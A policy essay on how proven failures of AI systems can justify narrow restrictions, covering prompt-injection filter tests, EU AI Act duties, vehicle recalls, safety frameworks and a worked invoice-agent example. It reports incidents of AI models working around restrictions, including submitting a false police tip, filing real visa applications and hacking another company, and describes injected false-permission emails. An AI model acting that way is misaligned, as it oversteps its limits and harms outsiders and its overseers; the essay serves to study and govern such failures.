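Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard filter on 8,400 emails, half of which falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to act. Given one email of each kind, one version would rate the false claim as more suspicious 43% of the time and the other 59%, while guessing would achieve 50%. The filters saw only the emails, and nobody can recognise a false claim of permission without knowing what the user permitted. This is direct evidence against relying on these two filters to detect such claims.

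*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) presents impossibility results for defences wrapped around a model, with the theory verified in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The check establishes that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. To apply the results to a given product, someone must still establish that the product satisfies those assumptions.

### From a class of models to a named system

Results about a class of language models can support a rule for the whole class, just as a rule can cover all cars of a type when nobody can tell before use which ones have worn brakes. A buyer usually cannot tell whether an agent will resist an attack that nobody has tried yet, so it is reasonable to ask the developer for evidence before connecting the agent to a payroll system.

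The request has to be one that a developer can meet. If the NCSC is right, nobody can prove that a language model will never follow an injected instruction, so demanding such a proof would amount to a ban. But a developer can show that, in the software around the model, a separate program controls the tools, removes the agent's access to them before it reads untrusted text, and checks approvals against records.

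Until a developer supplies that evidence, a default limit such as the privilege rule or the Rule of Two is a sensible precaution. The nuclear regulator took a similar approach after LaSalle, and later relaxed some limits for plants with automatic protection. A default limit also burdens developers whose systems are sound, so they need a comparable way to have it relaxed.

Results about a whole class of models are a poor basis for banning a named system. Two companies may use the same model, one to summarise public web pages without any tools and the other to approve payments. The architecture argument applies equally to both, but a successful injection would do far more harm in the second. A ban on the model would end both uses, when a limit on unsupervised payments would address the dangerous one.

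Attacking a particular agent usually gives stronger evidence for restricting it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian needed at most 45 versions of an email for each scenario. An attack that works is a counterexample for that agent, and a measured success rate or a proven minimum rate of harm shows how serious the problem is. If no attack works, the agent's case remains undecided, and the default limit can stay in place while the developer gathers evidence.

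## AI law and company policy: what existing rules would do with a proof of failure

Federal rules specify who must restrict a bridge that rates too low, and by when. No comparable rule covers an AI system that someone has proved will fail. The EU's AI Act, US vehicle safety law and the main AI companies' safety frameworks all allow restrictions after a failure, but none of them lists formal proof of failure as a type of evidence. The response to a proof depends on whether it also shows that somebody has broken a duty.

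### A hiring model that rejects people with career breaks

Suppose a software company sells a model that screens job applications. The company has declared that the model wrongly rejects at most 5% of qualified applicants, both overall and among people with a gap of more than a year in their work history. Auditors run the model on 40,000 past applications from people whom experienced recruiters judged qualified. The model always gives the same answer to the same application, so one run of each is enough.

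| Applicants | Applications | Wrongly rejected | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of more than a year | 4,000 | 480 | 12% |
| No such gap | 36,000 | 1,080 | 3% |
| All | 40,000 | 1,560 | 3.9% |

The model stays within its limit overall but exceeds it for people with an employment gap. When the auditors replace each gap with an ordinary job and change nothing else, the model rejects only 120 of the 4,000, or 3%, so the gap accounts for most of the rejections.

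Anyone with the model and the archive can repeat the count. It proves the violation rate for the archive, but applying that rate to next year's applicants means assuming they resemble past ones. The result also depends on whether the recruiters were right about who was qualified.

### Which EU duties apply now

Most of the AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, and its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes recruitment. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them less than a month before that date. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

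Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Companies that follow these standards can presume they comply with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management.

The postponed articles cover risk management, instructions for use, accuracy, corrective action and the duties of deployers (the organisations that use a system). The authorities' enforcement powers were not postponed. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 82*, for example, gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which authorities can act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still poses a risk.

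For the hiring model, though, the authorities have little to enforce yet. They can order a provider (the company that puts a system on the market) to correct a breach of the Act, but the relevant duties do not apply yet. Their power over compliant systems may not help either. The article that classifies systems as high-risk has also been postponed, so a provider could argue that no hiring system is legally high-risk before December 2027. Until then, a woman rejected because of a career break might do better under discrimination law, since women take more long career breaks than men.

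Even after that date, the Act exempts operators of high-risk systems that were already on the market, unless their design changes significantly. According to the European Parliament and Council, a provider that has sold one unit before the deadline may keep selling units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

This exemption could discourage repairs. If retraining the hiring model counts as a significant change, a provider that learns of the career-break failure from a certificate would take on all the high-risk duties by fixing it, but could avoid them by leaving the model alone.

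### Risk management and declared accuracy

Suppose instead that the provider first sells the model in January 2028, when every duty applies, and the auditors report that summer.

*Article 9* of the EU AI Act requires providers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and to reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Providers must also test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance.

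The auditors' result makes the career-break failure a known risk, so the provider must analyse it and respond. But the Act does not set the 5% limit. If the provider had chosen a single limit for applicants overall, the model would have passed at 3.9%, and whether 12% is acceptable for one group would be a matter of judgement.

The appropriate response depends on the kind of proof. Replacing the gaps with jobs removed most of the failures, which suggests that a better design could do the same. If applications lacked information that every model needs, the provider would instead have to collect it, hand the decision to a person or withdraw the model from that use.

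*Article 15*, in the Commission's edition, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" without giving a number. It also requires the provider to declare the model's accuracy in the instructions for use. This makes the certificate much more useful, because anyone can compare the declared 5% error rate with the proven 12% without deciding what accuracy is appropriate. A discrepancy is harder to show if the provider declares nothing about people with career breaks.

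Standards could eventually supply some of the missing numbers. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) compares the Act's terms with machine-learning research to help those writing standards, guidelines and benchmarks. Until the standards are finished, the provider largely chooses the specification that others will hold it to.

### A warning or a limitation in the instructions

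Under the Commission's text of *Article 13*, the instructions must describe known and foreseeable circumstances that affect the model's accuracy or may put people's fundamental rights at risk. They must also give the model's performance for specific groups "when appropriate". It would be hard to argue that including the 12% figure is inappropriate, so the provider should add it.

The wording of the new text determines how much it restricts employers. *Article 26* requires deployers to use a high-risk system in accordance with its instructions. If the instructions only report a 12% error rate, an employer can keep using the system as before. If they require employers to send every application with a gap of more than a year to a recruiter, an employer who ignores that instruction breaks the law. The same difference arises in helicopter manuals, which can print the height-velocity diagram as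 performance information or as a limitation.

In this example the limitation would be a small burden on employers. They would send 10% of the applications to a recruiter and let the model screen the other 90%, for which it meets its limit.

One of the 2026 amendments extends the duty to disclose failures to developers whose tools are turned into high-risk systems by others. If a company buys a general tool for summarising documents and turns it into a hiring system, the company becomes the provider of that system, and the original developer must tell it about "known limitations and failure modes". That disclosure would clearly include any failure certificate the developer already holds. The developer does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its tool into a high-risk system.

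### When someone has to act

The Commission's *Article 20* places the strongest duty on the provider. A provider that has "reason to consider" that its system does not conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider can check the auditors' count in an afternoon, so it could hardly deny having such a reason. Because the declared accuracy is wrong, the provider would probably have to act on this certificate. If it had declared only the overall figure, its lawyers could argue that the model still conforms.

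An employer may have to act even sooner. Under Article 26, if a deployer has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the system. EU product law defines such a risk as potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose, so the employer again has to make a judgement. The suspension also covers the whole system, not just the job applications on which it fails. An employer with only the old instructions might have to stop using the system for all applicants because of a failure that affects one in ten.

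If the provider does nothing, the authorities can take over. *Article 79* of the Commission's edition sets out the procedure:

1. An authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk evaluates whether it complies with the Act.
2. If it does not comply, the authority orders the provider or another responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The deadline is at most 15 working days.
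3. If the company does not take adequate action in time, the authority restricts or prohibits the system on its national market, or withdraws or recalls it.
4. The measure counts as justified if no other member state and not the Commission objects within three months.

A certificate should speed up the evaluation. Market surveillance authorities can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, so they could rerun the count themselves. The count cannot settle whether rejecting qualified people with career breaks is a risk to fundamental rights, so the authorities would still have to decide that.

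A provider cannot fully protect itself by choosing a lenient specification. If a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk, the authority must require measures that remove it under *Article 82*, in the Commission's edition. An authority could therefore act on the 12% rate even if the provider had promised only an overall rate of 5%. The Commission then reviews whether the measure was justified.

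The rules also allow a restriction that closely fits the failure region. When the same company develops both the hiring system and the general-purpose model behind it, the Commission's AI Office supervises the system. During an investigation, the company can offer a commitment, such as never letting the model decide on applications with a gap of more than a year. The AI Office can make the commitment binding and reopen the case if the company breaks it or the facts change materially. It can also impose periodic penalties for a breach, of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover per day.

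### A ban that refers to reproducible results

The Act comes closest to using a failure certificate in its ban on certain AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers systems made for that purpose. It also covers other systems if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The exemption for systems already on the market does not apply to this ban.

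A proven minimum rate would be good evidence that an outcome is reproducible. If a prompt produces a banned image in at least a quarter of attempts, anyone can confirm the result within a few tries. A proven rate of one in 2.5 million, such as the one tree search established for harmful answers from a small Llama model, would probably not be enough. Even with a high rate, the authority would still have to assess whether the outcome was foreseeable and whether the safeguards were adequate.

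The European Parliament and Council explain that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or make it sufficiently unlikely. A provider can therefore comply even if its system sometimes fails, which is sensible for models whose output is partly random. The Parliament and Council do not specify how low the failure rate must be.

### What counts as a defect in a vehicle

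US vehicle safety law has no approval stage at which a regulator could demand a safety proof. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) deals with defects afterwards. The statute defines defects to include those in a vehicle's performance. A manufacturer that finds a safety-related defect must report it to NHTSA, notify owners and fix it free of charge. NHTSA confirmed in 2016 that these rules cover automated vehicles' software.

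The main court test comes from *United States v. General Motors* (1975), which concerned pickup truck wheels that had broken, sometimes under heavy loads. A federal appeals court held that a vehicle has a defect if it is subject to "a significant number of failures" in normal operation. This includes failures from misuse that the manufacturer could foresee, but not from ordinary wear. The number must be more than trivial but need not be a large share of the vehicles, and the court considered how important the part is to safety. The government must also show that the defect creates an unreasonable risk of accidents.

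The court allowed the government to rely on the record of failures without identifying their engineering cause. This approach suits neural networks because an investigator can often show that a network fails without being able to explain why.

Suppose analysts prove that an automated car illegally passes a stopped school bus in 12% of a defined set of situations. If each of 3,000 cars meets one such situation a year, the fleet will commit about 360 violations annually, which is surely significant. If each car meets one only once in 10,000 years, the fleet will commit one violation about every 28 years, and the case for a recall is very weak.

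It is less certain that a court would accept a calculation made before any car had failed on the road. A vehicle can be "subject to" failures that have not happened yet, but the judges in 1975 were ruling on wheels that had already broken. A manufacturer would probably challenge the simulator or the model of the car, and the government would want to reproduce at least some of the failures on a test track.

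### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

Waymo's driverless taxis had a well-documented failure of this kind in 2025. On 22 September, one of them drove around a stopped school bus that was letting children off in Atlanta. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. In November, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during the hours when children were getting on and off buses.

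Waymo declined and relied on a software update, which it had finished installing by 17 November. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The recall required no garage visits because the remedy was the update, which the cars already had. The district recorded violations after the update, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, began its own inquiry.

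Each of the 19 incidents is a counterexample to the claim that Waymo's cars obey the rule to stop for a school bus with its stop signals on. Together they showed where the cars fail well enough to support a restriction, even though nobody outside the company knew the cause. They do not give a violation rate because they leave out the buses for which the cars stopped correctly.

The district's proposal would have prevented many harmless trips, because most trips at those hours never pass a stopped bus. But unlike the update, it did not require anyone to understand the fault, and later violations showed that the update had left part of the failure region in place. A better response would have been to limit driving during school runs until tests showed that the update worked. Waymo could have made the limit less disruptive by avoiding only the streets on the district's bus routes.

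Federal recall law lists repair, replacement and refund as remedies, not restrictions on use, but a manufacturer can still restrict a vehicle through its software. In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars to disable a feature that let them roll slowly through stop signs. States have more direct control, because they decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads. After a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine in August 2023, California's motor vehicle department had the company halve its fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits two months later, after another Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

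Halving the fleet roughly halves the number of accidents, whatever their cause, without changing the chance that a particular car will fail. It is a reasonable first step when investigators know that a system fails but not where.

### Capability triggers and failure triggers

In frontier safety frameworks, AI companies describe how they will manage the most severe risks from their most advanced models. Most of the restrictions in these frameworks depend on what a model can do. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, a model is rated "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help people with basic training create a known threat. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing the model. Google DeepMind's framework uses "critical capability levels" in a similar way, and Anthropic's policy also sets capability thresholds.

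A failure trigger would apply to a model that does a job badly or breaks a rule. The hiring model's 12% error rate would not meet any of these capability thresholds. Making the model more accurate would remove the failure, but greater capability also brings a model closer to the thresholds.

A poor test result also means different things under the two kinds of trigger. If a model repeatedly fails to plan a cyberattack, the company may conclude that the model needs fewer safeguards, although a better prompt might have succeeded. If the same model repeatedly fails to follow a safety rule, the company has a reason to restrict it. One example is enough to prove either a dangerous capability or a failure to follow a rule.

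Failure certificates matter more once a model has crossed a capability threshold, because the company then has to show that its safeguards work. A proof that the model gives hazardous answers to at least 5% of a defined set of prompts would be strong evidence against a claim that its safeguards are sufficient. But under the frameworks, the company still decides whether they are sufficient, and no rule automatically blocks release because of such a proof.

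Usage policies come closer to covering the hiring model. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 forbid customers from automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review. This restriction applies to the whole category, however accurate the model is, so it needs no proof of failure. An employer could still use a certificate to find where review matters most. Recruiters who review only the applications the model accepted will never see the 480 it wrongly rejected.

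### Anthropic's suspension of internet access

Companies also impose restrictions after failures, without waiting for a model to reach a capability threshold. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

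In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. A capability threshold would probably not have prevented this, because filling in a web form takes very little skill. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and the company had released it under the lower of the two safety standards it was then using, because it showed less dangerous capability than larger models.

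The incidents proved only that particular models had failed in particular runs. Most evaluations with internet access had presumably caused no trouble, so the suspension covered far more than the known failures. It was still sensible, because Anthropic could not list in advance the websites or tasks on which a model might misbehave, and evaluations without live access are somewhat less realistic but do no harm to outsiders.

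Cutting the internet connection also addressed the way the models had failed, by working around restrictions. A model could have worked around a new instruction to stay off government websites too, but it cannot reach them without a connection. The suspension covered evaluations, but some of the unintended actions had occurred during Anthropic's ordinary internal use, where staff may need the internet for their work.

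Anthropic could respond only to failures it had noticed. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". A company that relies on incidents to trigger restrictions needs to detect them quickly, because until it does, the system keeps running under the old rules.

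## Writing a restriction from a failure certificate: steps and objections

Before a proof of failure leads to a restriction on an AI system, people must decide whether the broken requirement should be enforced and whether to repair, restrict or withdraw the system. If they restrict it, they must also decide where to set the limit, who will enforce it and what will cause it to be reconsidered.

### Narrowing a claim of safety

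Developers of hazardous systems often write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A defeater is a fact or doubt that undermines part of that argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. A failure certificate is a rebutting defeater, while a complaint that the testers tried too few cases is an undercutting one.

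The difference determines how a developer can respond. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies a method in which a general doubt leaves a claim "unsupported" if reviewers confirm the doubt or cannot settle it. If they confirm a defeater that contradicts the claim exactly, the claim is false. More testing may provide the support a claim lacks, but if the claim is false, the developer has to change the system or claim less. For example, the developer might add "except invoices for part of an order" to the claim "The agent pays invoices as accurately as a clerk", and that exception is already most of an operating restriction.

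In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record for each defeater, based on a review of 46 publications. The record includes the system's version, the conditions in which the defeater applies, the risk that remains after the remedy and the events that should prompt a new review. They warn that without a defined scope, people may ignore a failure or assume it applies more widely than it does.

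### A payment agent with a proven error rate

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that by early 2026 developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, many of them for finance and business operations. The payment agent in this example and all its figures are invented.

A company's agent handles 10,000 supplier invoices a month. It compares each invoice with the order and the delivery records, then pays it. The specification is that the agent never pays more than the company owes. Of the monthly invoices, 1,000 bill for part of an order because the supplier has delivered only some of the goods. Auditors test the agent on 2,000 randomly drawn past invoices of this kind, and it overpays on 120 of them, or 6%. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 5.0% to 7.1%, so the proven minimum error rate is 5%.

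The company also knows the following about part-order invoices:

- Clerks overpay on 1% of them.
- A clerk costs $10 more per invoice than the agent.
- An overpayment loses 20% of the invoice's value on average, after recoveries.
- The average invoice is for $3,000, and errors are equally common on invoices of every size.

An overpayment therefore costs $600 on average. The agent makes at least 4 more overpayments per 100 invoices than a clerk would, which costs at least 0.04 × $600 = $24 per invoice. The agent saves $10 per invoice, so the net loss is at least $14 per invoice, or $14,000 a month.

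The agent would break even at an error rate of 1% + 10/600, or about 2.7%. The proven minimum is higher than that, so the company can act without knowing the true rate. If the interval had run from 2% to 4%, the auditors would have needed a larger sample to tell whether the true rate was above 2.7%.

### Whether the specification deserves enforcement

A better specification for this purpose than "never overpays", which the clerks also violate, is that the agent's extra errors on each kind of invoice cost no more than the agent saves. The 5% minimum proves that the agent violates the cost specification, which a single overpaid invoice does not.

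Giving a specification legal force requires a further reason, such as harm to people who did not choose the system. This company loses only its own money and can decide for itself. If a bank used the agent to pay bills from customers' accounts, the customers would lose money when it failed, and a regulator would have grounds to step in.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee, built from a model of the world, a specification and a verifier that checks the system against both. They think the specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The same reasoning applies to a failure certificate that a regulator will enforce.

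### Repair, restrict or withdraw

Suppose the agent overpays because it overlooks earlier invoices for the same order, and the developer needs three months to fix this. The company can restrict the agent until then. If the agent instead overpaid because the delivery records did not show which goods had arrived, a better model would not help. The company would have to improve its records or leave these invoices to people who can phone the warehouse.

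Restricting the agent only on part-order invoices is much cheaper than withdrawing it altogether. Withdrawal would avoid the $14,000 monthly loss, but the company would give up $10 on each of the other 9,000 invoices, or $90,000, assuming the agent is as accurate as the clerks on those.

The restriction can be narrower still, because an overpayment costs more on a large invoice while a clerk's time costs the same. At the proven minimum rate, the agent's extra errors cost 0.8% of an invoice's value (0.04 × 20%), which exceeds $10 only for invoices above $1,250.

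### Setting the boundary

At the upper end of the interval, 7.1%, the extra errors cost 1.22% of an invoice's value and the break-even point falls to about $820. The certificate therefore justifies using a clerk above $1,250 but leaves invoices between $820 and $1,250 undecided. A limit of $1,000 leaves a margin of $250. A bridge's weight limit needs a much wider margin, but a slightly wrong limit does little harm here because a clerk and the agent cost nearly the same close to the break-even point.

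If 600 of the 1,000 part-order invoices are above $1,000 and average $4,500, sending those 600 to clerks saves at least 600 × ($36 − $10) = $15,600 a month. That is $1,600 more than sending all 1,000 to clerks would save.

The boundary depends on the invoice amount and whether the invoice covers a whole order. The payment software should take both from the company's purchasing records, because the agent's errors may come from misreading the invoice. Suppliers might also split their bills to stay under the limit, so the company should watch for a rise in invoices just below $1,000. Because a boundary can omit a variable that matters, as the reactors' power-flow map did, the auditors should check whether the errors cluster by supplier or currency.

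The finance department is the natural enforcer because it controls the payment software, but only the developer can repair the agent or warn its other customers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) discusses this choice for AI law in general. Rules that fall only on the businesses adapting a model to a particular use may burden small firms and miss the large companies with the most influence over the technology.

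### The resulting rule

For the example, the rule could read:

> The agent may not approve an invoice of more than $1,000 that covers part of an order; a clerk must decide it instead. This limit applies to the current version and every later one until a version makes no more than 27 errors in an independent test on 2,000 new invoices of this kind.

With 27 errors in 2,000, the upper end of the interval is just under 2%. The break-even rate for these larger invoices is 1% + 10/900, or 2.1%. An agent as accurate as the clerks would pass about 95% of the time. The invoices must be new to the developer, who could otherwise train the agent on the test.

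The old proof does not cover a new version of the agent, so the new version's error rate on these invoices is unknown. It is reasonable to keep the limit until the company tests the new version, because clerks are available and the test is cheap. The company should also recheck the agent on ordinary invoices, since a repair can cause new errors elsewhere.

The company, the developer or a regulator could impose the same limit in different forms:

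| Form | Illustrative version | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability restriction | The payment software removes the agent's approval tool for these invoices | It works even if the agent errs or someone manipulates it | It protects only companies that install it |
| Usage policy | The developer's terms forbid customers from letting the agent approve these invoices without a clerk | It covers every customer at once | Customers may ignore it without the developer noticing |
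| Regulatory condition | A regulator permits banks to use the agent on customers' accounts only if they block these approvals and report test results | A bank that breaks the condition can lose its permission | Changing the condition may take longer than repairing the agent |

The capability restriction is enough for this company. The regulatory condition in the table requires a bank to install the same block and adds a penalty for removing it.

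### Punishing developers for finding failures

If the developer had kept the auditors out, it would face no restriction and no repair bill. Rules that restrict a system once someone proves it will fail may therefore discourage developers from letting anyone look for a proof.

One of the unintended actions that Anthropic reported in October shows how a company might come to fear reporting. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The White House's new AI task force then told developers that they must disclose such incidents immediately. It added that "a failure to take responsibility will not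 be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A duty to disclose makes it riskier for a company to stay silent about incidents it knows of, but the company can still avoid having anything to disclose by not looking for them.

By November the task force was also urging agencies to give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The proposal was mainly meant for companies that suffer AI-driven cyberattacks, so it may not help a developer whose own model fails.

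Several proposals would protect developers more directly:

- GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends trying out safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that report early and candidly. It would also make developers report near misses, plan repairs and show that they have carried them out.
- *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protection from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. Developers could also pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith.

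These proposals would work best if penalties depended on what a developer does after finding a failure. In the example, the developer would face no penalty for the 120 errors in the test, but would be liable for hiding them from customers who kept using the agent on large part-order invoices.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) responds to developers who fear that the information they hand over will lead to stricter regulation. It argues that any such regulation would come from people acting on evidence, which is the purpose of gathering it. This is a good defence of reporting duties, but developers still have a reason to avoid looking for such evidence.

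Competition can discourage disclosure too. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which a laboratory's warning about a dangerous capability also reveals how far its research has advanced, which may lead competitors to speed up. The most advanced laboratories therefore withhold warnings more often. In the model, paying laboratories to report produces more warnings but makes each one more likely to set off a race. Adding a confidential channel can reduce that effect. A proof that an agent overpays invoices reveals a weakness rather than progress, so rivals have less reason to speed up, although customers may leave.

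Outside testers need protection from developers. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools prohibit or discourage the study and disclosure of their flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that companies promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers or close their accounts. The company should not be the only judge of good faith, since it could then withdraw protection from anyone whose results embarrass it.

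*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (Johnson, 2026) reports that HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, introduced a voluntary framework in January 2026 to give AI testers more legal certainty. But Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of the ten bills it examined.

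### Untested conditions and convenient specifications

Once part-order invoices carry a warning, staff may assume that the agent handles all other invoices well, although nobody has tested it on them. The operators at Washington Nuclear made the same assumption about the area outside their closed region.

The company can reduce this danger by recording what the auditors searched and by sampling the rest. If the agent makes no errors on 300 randomly chosen ordinary invoices, the upper end of the interval for its error rate is 1.2%, well below the break-even rate for an average loss of $600. But that limit applies to ordinary invoices as a whole, and an uncommon type, such as invoices in a foreign currency, might barely appear in the sample.

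Dalrymple and colleagues rank verification methods on a scale from 0 to 10. Level 8 includes methods that measure how much of the space remains unchecked after a limited search. Including that figure in every failure certificate would make it harder to mistake a report on one kind of invoice for a report on the whole agent.

People can also choose a specification to get the result they want. An opponent of the agent could insist on "never overpays" and prove a failure with a single overpaid invoice. A vendor could promise at most 5% errors across all invoices and pass, as the hiring model did with its overall limit. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) makes a similar complaint about AI companies' safety frameworks, in which the developer selects the risks, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are sufficient.

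The remedy is for someone other than the developer or its opponents to choose the specification before the search begins, and to apply it also to the clerks who would replace the agent. If the clerks would fail too, the specification cannot justify the replacement. The specification must also require the agent to pay suppliers what they are owed. Otherwise, the agent could pass by refusing every difficult invoice. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that usually tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it.

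Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders try to defeat the developer's safety case, because people who want to show that their system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. They cite an outside review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system.

### Restrictions that last too long or cover too much

A restriction may outlast the flaw because nobody is responsible for removing it. The payment agent's rule addresses this by giving the developer a test to pass. If the company kept the limit after a successful repair, it would waste $6,000 a month on clerks for the 600 large invoices. Even a test costing $10 per invoice, or $20,000 in total, would pay for itself in less than four months. An automatic expiry date is simpler but would let an unrepaired agent resume overpaying. Any date the company sets should be a deadline for the retest.

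One objection is that a broad ban may cost more than the failures it prevents. That is true in this example, where full withdrawal would give up $90,000 to avoid a $14,000 loss. This is a reason to match the restriction closely to the failure region, which is possible only if someone can observe the region's boundary and the system cannot get around the limit.

Those conditions may not hold for the systems that worry legislators most. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports on a bipartisan bill that would let the US Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm. The bill cites an incident in which OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it. A system that can break into another company's computers might also get around a narrow restriction, so a power to shut it down is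 a sensible backup, though a shutdown would be far too severe a response to overpaid invoices.

### Allowed until proved unsafe, or forbidden until proved safe

A default rule determines whether people may use an agent before anyone has tested it. US law allows new cars by default but not new helicopters, which the FAA must certify first.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that AI developers should have to understand their products' potential harms fully before selling them. It borrows from a dissenting judge in an international case about nuclear tests, who reasoned that the party creating a danger often holds most of the information about it. Dalrymple and colleagues would put the burden of proof on developers only above certain levels of risk or capability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also argues that developers should demonstrate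 safety, and that governments must build the expertise to check their claims.

This default keeps out safe systems when nobody can prove they are safe. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no fixed verification program can certify every safe case. Evidence short of proof can also be hard to assemble. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-component fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, a developer would need 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95.

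A simple calculation shows when each default makes sense. Let p be the chance that an untested use is unsafe, V its value if it is safe, and L the net loss if it is not. Allowing the use is worthwhile on average if (1 − p)V is greater than pL, or

p < V/(V + L)

For the 9,000 ordinary invoices, V is $90,000 a month. If the agent's average loss on them equaled the minimum proved for part-order invoices, L would be 9,000 × $14, or $126,000. The company should allow the use unless it thinks the chance of such a fault is above 42%. If the same benefit came with a possible loss of $1 billion, p would have to be below about 1 in 11,000, which a developer could hardly show without something close to a safety proof. The invoice calculation assumes that the company would notice the fault within a month, and L grows the longer the fault goes unnoticed.

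Where use is allowed by default, a failure certificate is a reason to end or limit permission that has already been given, so it matters a great deal whether outsiders may legally search for one. Where use is forbidden by default, the regulator can refuse without one, but the developer can learn from the certificate that more evidence will not establish the claim and that the system or the application has to change. The certificate can also support a counter-case, which is an argument against deployment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers develop one.

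A certificate can even help a developer get permission. A bank that failed to win approval to use the payment agent on all invoices could apply again, this time excluding large invoices that cover part of an order. It would then have to prove the agent safe only on the remaining invoices.
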